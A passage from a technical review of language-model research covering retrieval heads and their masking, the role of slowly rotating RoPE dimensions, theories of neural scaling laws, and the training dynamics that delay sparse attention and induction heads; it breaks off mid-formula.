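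### How they differ from induction heads

Induction heads work only when the current token has occurred earlier. After the question "What is the secret passphrase?", the current token is a question mark, which doesn't occur in the needle, so literal induction can't locate the passphrase. A head that locates it has to match on the meaning of the question.

The distinction becomes less clear once the model has written the first part of the code. An induction head can then find that part in the needle and supply the rest. Because the head attends to exactly the token the model is about to write, Wu and colleagues' detector would give it a high retrieval score. Bayram's detector avoids most of this problem by using only the start of the answer.

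Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some induction heads copy single tokens while others copy whole words or names. When they disabled the single-token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. A random passphrase can't be paraphrased, so the needle test may depend more on literal copying than questions about ordinary documents do.

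### What happens without them

Bayram masked heads by setting their output to zero, on texts of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. With no heads masked, both models had a recall of 1.00. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, masking the 87 detected retrieval heads reduced recall to 0.00. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads, masking the 58 detected heads reduced recall to 0.58. Masking the same number of random other heads left recall at 1.00 in both models.

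*Targeted Retrieval* and similar work by other researchers found the same contrast with a stricter control, in which the random heads come from the same layers as the retrieval heads.

 

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that masking heads that fetch distant information made Qwen and Gemma models worse at producing the next item they had to find in a long text, and that masking random heads as a control did less harm. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) extends the result to much longer inputs by masking 5% of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images. On inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, masking heads identified on inputs of only 8,000 tokens cut text retrieval to 9.1% and image retrieval to zero.

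Researchers agree less about which heads matter. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that a detector based on copying misses heads that find relevant passages without copying from them. They scored heads by how much attention flows from the question to the relevant passage, using 70 realistic questions about long texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the top 32 heads on this measure almost eliminated needle retrieval, while masking the top 32 on the copying measure reduced it much less. The two sets had only 8 heads in common.

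The active heads also change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B met the copying criterion at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 met it at least once. Masking the heads active at each step hurt performance more than masking a fixed list of similar length. This comparison favours the changing list, because Lin and colleagues chose its heads by first running the model and seeing which ones pointed to the right token. When they masked the active heads, other heads began to retrieve, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 with 20 heads masked.

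Qwen may therefore have kept a recall of 0.58 in Bayram's experiment because the detector missed some of the heads that retrieve, or because other heads took over retrieval.

### Why slow rotation matters at a distance

Suppose a pair of entries forms an arrow of length a in the query and one of length b in the key, at a starting angle φ, and RoPE rotates the pair by ω radians per token. At a distance of r tokens, the pair contributes

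a · b · cos(φ + ωr)

to the dot product. A needle can be at any distance, so a useful pair must contribute a positive amount over the whole range. For the fastest pair, moving the needle by three tokens is enough to reverse the contribution.

In OLMo-2-7B, pair i, counting from 0 to 63, rotates by 500,000^(−2i/128) radians per token. Over 2,048 tokens, pair 32 turns by 2.9 radians, so a contribution that was fully positive at distance zero becomes almost fully negative. The 16 slowest pairs turn by at most 0.11 radians, so the same contribution from one of them would shrink by less than 1%.

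Trained models appear to favour these slow pairs. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found that the queries and keys of Google's Gemma 7B are largest in the slow pairs. The fast pairs were prominent mainly in heads that attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token.

*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025) provided the first causal evidence. Chiang and Yogatama gave three models 20 documents and a question that one of the documents answered, then masked parts of the query vectors in heads that attended strongly to the documents. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the 32 fastest-rotating of each query vector's 128 entries lowered average accuracy only from 54.1% to 53.4%, while masking the 32 slowest lowered it to 15.2%.

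In that model, the effect of masking depended on how far the answer was from the question. When Chiang and Yogatama masked only the 16 slowest entries, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% if the answer was in the first document, farthest from the question, but rose slightly, from 48.6% to 52.0%, if it was in the last. The contrast was weaker in OLMo-2. Qwen2.5 lost about the same amount of accuracy wherever the answer was, so its slow entries also matter at shorter range.

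Bayram repeated the experiment with the needle test and added controls. Bayram placed the needle halfway through a text of 4,096 tokens and zeroed a growing number of entries in OLMo-2-7B's 30 strongest retrieval heads at once.

| Entries zeroed per head (of 128) | Recall, slowest entries | Recall, random entries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
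| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Recall was about 0.18 without the 32 slowest entries, compared with 0.98 without 32 random ones. Random removal also became harmful at 64 entries, but by then it included about half of the slow entries. Zeroing the 16 slowest entries in other heads from the same layers left recall at 1.00. When Bayram zeroed the 16 slowest entries in the retrieval heads, prediction of ordinary text barely changed, so the damage was largely specific to retrieval. The damage was less specific in Qwen2.5-7B, where the same intervention made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

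The number of heads disabled matters as much as the number of entries zeroed. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the slow entries in 30 retrieval heads changed almost nothing, but zeroing them in all 97 detected heads lowered recall by 0.69. Disabling too few heads can therefore make a necessary mechanism look irrelevant.

### How far to trust these results

Bayram is the paper's only author, and nobody has independently reproduced its experiments. The whole-head masking stops at 4,096 tokens and the frequency experiments at 8,192, although some of these models accept 128,000. Other studies partly address these limits. Besides the masking at 131,000 tokens, Wu and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads made models worse at answering questions about recent news articles, and Chiang and Yogatama used documents that are more realistic than text with a hidden passphrase.

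The choice of detector is a more serious problem. Bayram compared the quick detector with a stricter one that follows attention while the model writes the code. Of the heads that at least one detector selected, both selected 47% in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5. Bayram then repeated the frequency experiment in Qwen2.5 and Mistral with heads from the stricter detector, and recall fell to about zero in both. The conclusion about slow rotation therefore still holds with the stricter detector, but the lists of heads are provisional. In one run on Mistral, zeroing slow entries in the supposedly uninvolved control heads had also destroyed recall. Doing so had no effect when Bayram used the stricter detector, which suggests that the quick one had left important heads in the control group.

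*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that the choice of replacement value affects which components appear to matter, and that zero can lie far outside a head's normal output range. Some of the damage from masking may therefore come from the unusual value rather than the missing information. The random-head controls make this unlikely to be the full explanation, but they can't rule it out for the retrieval heads.

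The rest of the network can also compensate for the damage, more fully in some models than in others. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six Pythia models, using sentences in which the model must name Mary and not John. The study measured how far the score for "Mary" exceeded the score for "John", and compared the models at a point where masking removed 0.5 points of direct support for "Mary". In the model with 410 million parameters, other components compensated for the entire loss. In the model with 12 billion, 0.38 points of the loss remained.

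Much of the repair in the small model came from heads that normally lower the answer's score. They respond to the signal from the retrieval heads, so they lower the score less when that signal disappears. A small drop after masking is therefore weak evidence that a model makes little use of its retrieval heads. The tests used single sentences, though, and the repair may work differently over thousands of tokens.

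### Why another model might lack them

Masking shows that a particular model needs certain heads for a particular behaviour. A masked OLMo-2 resembles a model that never learned to retrieve, but the experiment can't show why a model would fail to learn this. Such a model might have trained on too few tokens, on unsuitable text, or with an architecture that makes retrieval hard to learn.

Comparing the number of heads across models doesn't settle this either. Bayram detected 42 retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B, 47 in Llama 3.1 8B, 59 in Qwen2.5-7B and 87 in OLMo-2-7B. These models differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, so we can't attribute the different counts to any one of these factors. The count also changes during training, and in OLMo-2 it rises sharply only after about 2 trillion tokens.

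In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) isolated one architectural cause, head dimension. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on the same data, with either 32 attention heads of 128 entries each or 8 heads of 512, which gives the same total. After training on long texts, the model with narrow heads scored 35.9 out of 100 on a set of mostly retrieval tasks, and the one with wide heads scored 50.9. Their losses during the initial training had been nearly the same.

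The wide-headed model retrieved better without seeing more text, but someone who tested only the narrow-headed model might have blamed its weak retrieval on too little training. Tokui and colleagues trained each of these models only once. At 0.6 billion parameters, with three runs per design, wide heads also scored higher, 41.2 to 31.3, but individual runs varied widely. The experiment also doesn't show whether narrow heads would catch up with more training.

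Retrieval heads in a finished model can still improve. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers over those of a copy with its retrieval heads masked. Its average score on a range of tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7, although the training examples averaged fewer than 600 tokens. The retrieval scores of the targeted heads rose, while those of other heads barely changed. Masking other heads in the copy instead raised the model's average only to 47.2. The advantage of masking retrieval heads was less clear in Qwen3-8B, where masking random heads worked slightly better at the same length.

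The content of the training text matters too. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) trained copies of the same models on either real or artificial examples to answer questions about texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On one task, Llama-3-8B scored 0.83 after training on real examples and at most 0.49 after training on artificial ones. Artificial examples that led to lower scores tended to produce fewer retrieval heads. Even when the heads were largely the same, they retrieved information less effectively.

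Zhao and colleagues then patched activity from the better model's heads into the same heads of the weaker one, which improved its answers. This links part of the weakness to those heads. Zhao's team could trace the weakness to the training data only because they had chosen the data themselves and started every copy from the same model.

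## Theory: how much text is needed before a pattern can be detected

Researchers have also tried to predict which patterns a model can learn from a given amount of ordinary text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart calculate how far back a model can usefully look after training on a given number of tokens. Michaud and colleagues use their quantization model to calculate how rare a skill can be and still be learned from that much text.

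### When a correlation rises above the noise

Suppose "rain" and "umbrella" each make up one token in a thousand. If the two words were unrelated, "umbrella" would come exactly 20 tokens after "rain" at about one position in a million. Suppose the true rate is three in a million. A text of a million tokens would then contain about three such pairs instead of one, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. With 100 million tokens, there would be about 300 pairs instead of 100, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

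Cagnetta and colleagues apply this reasoning to all pairs of tokens at once. For each distance n, they define a table with one entry for every earlier token μ and later token ν:

C(μ, ν; n) = Pr(μ, then ν n tokens later) − Pr(μ) · Pr(ν)

In the example, the entry for "rain" and "umbrella" at a distance of 20 is two in a million. They measure the overall strength of the correlations at distance n by the table's largest singular value, which is the strength of the most prominent pattern running through all the pairs. This strength falls with distance roughly as n^(−β). A learner has to estimate the table from P tokens of text, and the random error in that estimate shrinks as P^(−1/2). The strongest correlation at distance n therefore becomes detectable when

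n^(−β) > c / √P, or P > c² · n^(2β)

where c is a constant. Solving for n gives the greatest usable distance:

n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The measured β was 0.88 for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At that value, doubling the usable distance takes 2^1.76, or about 3.4, times as much text, and increasing it tenfold takes about 58 times as much. The standard error on β is 0.06, so the tenfold figure could plausibly be from 44 to 76. For WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, β was 0.94, so the same increase in distance takes slightly more text.

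### From usable distance to loss

Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, but by less and less. Let Hₙ be the lowest average loss that any model could reach from the n preceding tokens alone. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its final value as a power law:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

Counting sequences can't provide Hₙ for more than a few tokens of context, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens already allows 550 billion sequences of three. Hₙ was instead estimated by training models on more and more text and recording the loss at positions with exactly n tokens of context. For short contexts, this loss eventually stopped improving, and the level it reached was the estimate of Hₙ. The resulting γ was 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. Several kinds of model, including some that aren't transformers, gave similar values, so γ seems to be a property of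 the text.

A model trained on P tokens can lose accuracy in two ways. It can't use anything beyond n*(P), and it may make poor use of what lies within that distance. If the second kind of error disappears quickly as the text grows, the first determines how fast the loss falls:

L(P) − H∞ ∝ n*(P)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories the exponent is 0.325 / 1.76, or 0.185. Ten times as much text should remove about a third of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss should take about 42 times as much text.

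The condition about the second kind of error matters because attention heads can be slow to find a pattern even when the text contains plenty of evidence for it. Cagnetta's team checked the condition for contexts of up to 12 tokens, using models trained on at least ten times the threshold amount of text for each length. In every case the remaining error shrank faster than the overall loss. They expect the condition to fail for shallow networks, whose loss would then decrease more slowly than the formula predicts.

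### Tests on stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate GPT-2-style transformer, mostly with about 98 million parameters, for each amount of text. They plotted loss against the amount of text, with one curve for each context length n. The curves for longer contexts start to fall later and end lower. If the theory is right, the amount of text at which a curve turns should grow as n^(2β), and its height should shrink as n^(−γ). When they rescaled the curves by these factors, the curves lined up as a single curve. On TinyStories, the match was visibly worse with β outside the range 0.82 to 0.94. This is a more demanding test than comparing a single slope, because the curve for every context length has to turn at the predicted amount of text.

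The slopes also agreed. The ranges in the middle column below are one standard error either way, and those in the last column are 95% confidence intervals from the eight smallest training sets.

| Text | Predicted loss exponent | Measured loss exponent |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.185 (0.172 to 0.198) | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.141 (0.116 to 0.166) | 0.147 to 0.161 |

Including the four largest TinyStories training sets lowered the measured range to between 0.149 and 0.175. The theory allows for some slowing because the usable distance eventually reaches the end of the model's context window.

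The evidence from WikiText is weaker. The central estimate of γ rests on only three context lengths, and β describes the correlations only up to about 32 tokens. Beyond that, they follow a different slope. On TinyStories, the curves for a model built like Meta's LLaMA matched best with a β of about 0.65, well below the value measured from the text. That β would imply a loss exponent of 0.25, but the model's loss fell at a rate consistent with 0.185. This exception is unexplained. The rule that detecting patterns at twice the distance takes 3.4 times the text may therefore be less general than the loss exponent.

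### Why some patterns escape the threshold

The usable distance in these experiments never exceeded a few tens of tokens, or several sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. If the TinyStories exponent held at longer distances, extending the usable distance from 30 tokens to 3,000 would take about 3,300 times as much text.

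A transformer may not need this much text for every pattern. The calculation assumes that a model learns each distance separately, from that distance's own statistics, but a head that matches content regardless of position can apply what it learned at 50 tokens to a match at 5,000. This may be why Wu and colleagues found mostly the same retrieval heads in Llama 2 before and after its training on long texts. There is also direct evidence that the threshold isn't a universal limit. On artificial languages with a hierarchical grammar, transformers trained to predict the last token matched the theory, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, learned from less data. Cagnetta's team cautions that this advantage may not extend to natural language.

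The threshold also applies only to correlations between two tokens at a time. Suppose the next token is "1" when exactly one of two earlier bits is 1, and "0" otherwise. If the bits are random, neither alone makes either value more likely, so every relevant entry in the table is zero and no amount of text would raise it above the noise. A model can still learn the pattern from the two bits together, but this theory can't predict how much text it needs.

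### How rare a pattern can be

Each entry in the table of correlations depends on both rarity and reliability, since it equals the frequency of the cue multiplied by how far the cue shifts the odds of the later token. The two don't cost the same, though. If a cue makes up a share f of all tokens and shifts the probability of the later token by d, the usual formula for sampling error gives

text needed ∝ 1 / (f · d²)

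Detecting a cue takes twice as much text if the cue is half as common, and four times as much if it shifts the odds half as far.

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues deals only with frequency. It gives the k-th most useful skill a frequency pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1)). Once the first n skills are learned, the remaining skills have a combined frequency proportional to n^(−α), and the avoidable loss falls at the same rate.

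To connect this with training data, the theory assumes that a network learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of examples, τ. With D training samples, the last skill it learns is the nth, where D · pₙ = τ. This gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), so the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If τ were 1,000, for example, a network would need a trillion tokens to learn a skill that is useful once per billion.

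Network size has a similar effect in this model. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and its avoidable loss falls as N^(−α). A network lacks the rarest skills if it is too small or has seen too little text, so a missed rare pattern isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model to training with several passes over one corpus, and assumes that repetition creates no new rare skills. Under this assumption, a network's size and the amount of distinct text together limit how many skills it can learn, so repeating text is no substitute for adding new text.

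### Evidence for skills learned one at a time

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each task was to decide whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Pairwise correlations can't reveal this kind of pattern, because knowing any single bit doesn't help predict the answer. The average loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted power laws, while the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when the data have the assumed structure, but the networks were small and had no attention heads, and the tasks were independent by design.

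Real text fits less neatly. Among Pythia models of different sizes, predictions for some tokens went from bad to good at one size, but predictions for most tokens improved at several. Michaud's team call the second kind of token polygenic, a term from genetics, meaning that several skills contribute to each prediction. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the abrupt changes may be noise.

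Michaud's team then tried to count the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those whose losses would change the model's parameters in similar ways. One group contained numbers that continued a sequence, such as the next item in a numbered list. Given how the loss falls with model size, the group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which is consistent with the theory because the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But α is the slope's magnitude minus 1, which should be only 0.08, so a measurement this rough barely constrains it.

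Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found that the learning times of individual tokens follow an approximate power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. When they aligned the tokens by learning time, the drop in loss had much the same shape for each token, so the shape of the overall loss curve depends mainly on how many tokens the model learns at each stage. They also gave more weight to training samples whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen period, and the validation loss fell 11% faster.

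These results support learning in steps more strongly than rarity as the cause. Learning time depended on context length as well as frequency. The S-shaped curve that Wang's team fitted allows only one main drop per token, so it would hide some of the gradual improvement that Michaud's team saw.

The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model leaves the dependencies between skills largely unexplored. An induction head, for instance, needs a previous-token head first, however often repeated text occurs. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with training steps. The Chinchilla figures show a gap in the same direction. Given their exponent of 0.34 for model size, the quantization model predicts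 an exponent of 0.34 / 1.34, or about 0.25, for data, but the measured value is 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes a "Domino" model in which the two exponents are equal, but doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling.

### Other explanations of the same power laws

According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a leading hypothesis is that scaling laws reflect the structure of the data. Dębowski, in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), derives the loss curve from the power law in word frequencies by first deriving how vocabulary and entropy grow with text length. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, solved a simplified case exactly. Their model predicts each token only from the one before it and has limited capacity to represent the vocabulary. The predicted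 curves closely matched results on real text, but a model with one token of context can't be used to study distant patterns.

Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* describes two kinds of data with one mathematical model. In the first kind, the data form separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, much like Michaud's skills. In the second, they form one continuous surface, which a network approximates more and more finely. Only the first kind gives a list of distinct patterns that a network has or hasn't learned.

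However, the loss can follow a power law even if the data doesn't. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. This is called superposition. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between many such directions is typically about 1/m, and the resulting interference makes the loss fall as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. Frequencies set the exponent only if the model represents the most common features without overlap and leaves out the rest, which is close to what the quantization model assumes. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition. In this account, a small model represents rare features indistinctly, whereas in the quantization model it doesn't represent them at all.

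For the amount of training, a competing explanation comes from attention itself. A head that must put nearly all its weight on one token needs a large gap between that token's score and the others, and Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, argue that widening this gap is the bottleneck. Let s be the typical spread of a head's scores. Once s is large, most of the remaining error comes from inputs where the best two candidates are nearly tied. The share of such inputs shrinks as 1/s, and so does the loss. The gradient that drives s upward is the slope of this loss, so it shrinks as 1/s². Over training time t, therefore,

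ds/dt ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

The exponent is one third however often each pattern appears in the text, as long as the text is varied enough to contain near ties.

In Pythia models, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power law with an exponent close to one third, and the scores in some attention heads grew at about the predicted rate. The next-token scores, which also pass through a softmax, did not keep growing this way. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore also trained a small Pythia model to reproduce another model's raw output scores, which removes the final softmax from the training objective. Some attention heads still showed the same slow growth. The final softmax therefore can't be the only bottleneck, but this doesn't prove that attention causes the whole power law.

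They also object that the analysis behind the usable-distance theory ignores the loss that no model can avoid. Ignoring it can greatly change the exponent. Suppose the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.3 when the text grows tenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.19. If 1.0 of that loss is unavoidable, the rest has fallen from 1.0 to 0.3, and the exponent is 0.52. Cagnetta and colleagues include the unavoidable loss, H∞, in their formulas, but they fitted their main slopes to the raw loss. Because they did this for both γ and the measured loss exponent, the two could agree and still both be too low. The objection doesn't affect β, which comes from counting tokens, so it affects the calculation of usable distance less than the calculation of loss.

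The two sides make different predictions about new data. In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore propose that the exponents are fixed and that changing the data or architecture changes only the constants multiplying the power laws. Cagnetta's team found different exponents for TinyStories and WikiText, and with eight training sets each, the ranges of measured exponents don't overlap. This is evidence against a fixed exponent only if the difference remains after subtracting each dataset's unavoidable loss.

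Yizhou Liu combines these ideas in a blog post, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, with separate terms for a model's width, depth and training. A fit to about 200 Chinchilla models gave a training exponent of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.01. Liu attributes the small gap between this and one third to differences in learning rate between the models. Liu concludes that language models need more training steps rather than more text, if the text is good and varied enough.

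This seems to contradict the quantization model, in which the amount of distinct text limits what a network can learn. The two conflict less when applied to a single pattern. If the text contains thousands of examples of the pattern and the relevant attention head still spreads its weight too widely, more training steps on the same text could help. If it contains only a handful, the text isn't varied enough to meet Liu's condition for that pattern, and the model needs text with more examples of it.

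## Theory: why training finds sparse attention patterns late

Even a common and reliable pattern can be slow to learn if it is sparse, because attention starts almost evenly spread over all T tokens. If only one token determines the answer, it supplies about 1/T of what the head copies, and the others supply noise. The gradient that would shift attention to that token is therefore very weak.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, calculated how long this phase lasts in a model simple enough to analyse. They hypothesise that learning a sparse attention pattern is especially likely to produce a long loss plateau followed by a sudden drop.

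### One relevant token among many

Each example in their task is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries each. The correct answer is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix W*, and the other vectors are irrelevant. The model computes

y = W · Σₜ αₜ xₜ

where αₜ is the attention on token t and W is a matrix of output weights. It has to learn to put all its attention on the last token and to make W equal to W*. Zucchet and colleagues gave it one adjustable score per position instead of queries and keys, and started all scores and output weights at zero. They also used the average gradient over all possible examples. The model therefore never runs short of data, and any delay comes from the optimisation alone.

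Under these assumptions, two numbers describe the whole model. The first, w, measures how far the output weights have moved towards W*. The other, Δa, is the gap between the last token's score and the score of every other token. The attention on the last token is then

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) · e^(−Δa))

which equals 1/T when the gap is zero. During training, the two numbers change as follows:

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1))

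dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) · [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1))]

The factor √d − αw is the model's remaining error. In the top equation, the output weights grow in proportion to this error and to the attention on the right token, minus a term for the noise from the other tokens. In the bottom equation, the score gap grows in proportion to the attention and, roughly, to the output weights. Noise speeds up this growth, because moving attention away from irrelevant tokens reduces the noise.

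The output weights w start at zero, so the bottom equation is also zero at first. The model's output is then the same wherever it attends, so changing the attention can't improve it. The output weights do get a signal, but a weak one of 1/(√d · T). As they grow, attending to the right token starts to lower the loss, so the gap widens. More attention to that token strengthens the signal for the output weights, and their growth makes attention shift toward it faster.

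Near the start, the solution is approximately

w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1, where λ = 1/(√d · T)

When w reaches 0.1, the score gap is only 0.005. The loss hardly changes in this phase, although the model is making the progress that leads to the later drop. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found similar hidden progress in the attention of small transformers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) found that the plateau nearly disappears when researchers supply the right attention pattern.

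### How long the plateau lasts

From the solution near the start, Zucchet and colleagues estimated the time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε of its initial value:

t ≈ (√d · T / 2) · ln(ε · √d · T)

The root applies only to d. With ε = 0.8, the plateau ends when the loss reaches a fifth of its initial value. For d = 64 and T = 512, the formula then gives about 16,600 units of training time. Doubling T to 1,024 raises this to about 36,000, or 2.2 times as long.

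They then simulated the full equations and fitted a power law to the results:

plateau = 1.51 · T^0.99 · B^(−0.99) · d^0.49

B is the number of times the relevant token occurs in the sequence. With one occurrence, this law gives about 5,600 units for T = 512 and 11,100 for T = 1,024. These times are shorter than the formula's because the formula's approximation assumes attention grows slowly, but the softmax makes it grow exponentially with the score gap. Doubling the sequence length still roughly doubles the time.

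Repeating the relevant token B times makes the pattern less sparse and shortens the plateau, because the copies together start with B/T of the attention. Zucchet and colleagues fitted T/B as a single quantity, so their fit assumes matching exponents for T and B, though it is extremely close.

A standard transformer also shows a plateau followed by a sudden drop, but the plateau's length scales with different exponents. Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four heads using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. They put the relevant token at a random position and marked it with an extra input feature. The plateau's length scaled as T^0.80 · B^(−0.80) · d^1.29.

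| Setting | Exponent of T | Plateau if T doubles | Exponent of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | 0.99 | 2.0 times as long | 0.49 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 0.80 | 1.7 times | 1.29 |
| One-layer transformer, plain gradient descent | 1.07 | 2.1 times | 1.44 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 0.57 | 1.5 times | 1.31 |
| Transformer, Adam, relevant token always in the same place | 0.29 to 0.30 | 1.2 times | 1.21 to 1.22 |

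Longer sequences delayed learning in every setting, but much less when the model could find the token by its position without having to recognise its content. On the hardest tasks, Adam was up to almost a hundred times faster than plain gradient descent.

In the hardest versions of the task, some runs were still on the plateau when training ended at 50,000 steps. These models were under-trained because they had trained for too few steps, even though every example they had seen contained the pattern.

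### Repetition across examples

Text also repeats across documents, as when many of them include the same famous person's biography. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the relevant token one particular vector with probability p, and a random vector otherwise. The output weights learn to handle the repeated vector long before the others. Attending to the right position then lowers the loss on examples with the repeated vector, so attention moves there early. This helps with the other examples too, because the right position is the same whichever vector occupies it.

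The length of the plateau is now proportional to

√d · T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

Repetition shortens the plateau by 44% with d = 64 and p = 0.2, and by 70% with d = 256. It also shortens the plateau when the model is tested only on examples without the repeated vector. This kind of repetition differs from making several passes over one corpus, since all the other tokens in each sequence are new.

The advantage of repetition is temporary. If a fifth of the examples contain the same vector, fewer are left for learning the other vectors, so a model trained without repetition eventually performs better. More realistic models can also overfit, unlike the simplified model.

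### Recalling pairs from the context

Zucchet and colleagues then studied a task that transformers usually solve with an induction head. The model reads a list of pairs such as "Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A", followed by "Z", and must answer "Y", the token that came after "Z" in the list. The pairings change with every sequence, so the model can't memorise them.

A four-layer transformer learned this suddenly. The previous-token pattern formed in its third layer and the matching pattern in its fourth at the same time, so the loss dropped only once. The time until accuracy reached 5% grew as V^0.79 · N^2.25, where V is the number of different tokens and N the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs made this time almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent on N is so high because the model has to learn two sparse patterns together, and each adds its own dependence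 on length.

Repetition within the sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences made it up to twice as fast, even on test sequences without repetition. Too much repetition produced models that did well in training but poorly on those test sequences. When the queried pair occurs several times, a model can score well by choosing the most frequent answer in the list, but this fails when every pair occurs once. In some runs with heavy repetition, test accuracy began to rise only late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this late rise to the few sequences without repetition that remained in the training data.

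### Three numbers that make an induction head

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the timing on a similar task with N pairs. They proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, whatever its size, only 19 independent numbers change during training. In their experiments only three of these became large, and a model restricted to those three learned in almost the same way. Together they form an induction head:

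- α controls how strongly the first layer attends from each answer in the list to the item before it.
- β controls how strongly the second layer matches the queried item with the items that the first layer has copied.
- γ controls how strongly the output depends on what the second layer retrieves.

They appear in reverse order, with γ first. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole list, which includes the right answer at a weight of roughly 1/(2N). Increasing γ makes use of this small signal and takes time proportional to N.

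The second layer can then start to learn while the first is still untrained. A token can attend only to earlier ones, so each answer averages over fewer tokens than the answers after it. An item therefore makes up a larger share of the average at its own answer than at any later one. This share is about 1/N, and the second layer's attention is also spread over the list, so the gradient for β is about 1/N². Learning β therefore takes time proportional to N².

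α grows roughly β times as fast as β, so it can grow quickly only once β has grown. The previous-token head forms last, even though it comes first in the circuit. The total time is proportional to N², and this exponent is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured. This supports their guess that each attention layer adds its own dependence on length. The agreement may be partly luck, though, because the proof assumes plain gradient descent and the measurement used Adam, which almost halved the exponent of T in the one-layer experiments.

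To prove the timing result, Muşat and colleagues also assumed that all inputs are perpendicular to one another and that the queried pair is always last in the list. The model can't exploit this fixed position because the position vectors are random, but the assumption makes the task less varied than a real one.

### When an easier pattern comes first

In ordinary text, a model can often predict a word without an induction head. After "Alan", a book on computer science usually continues with "Turing", and the model can memorise this pair. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the earlier theory to include such memorised pairs. The model learns them first, and the examples they solve then have almost no loss left. Those examples therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient for the induction head,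 which shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r) · v

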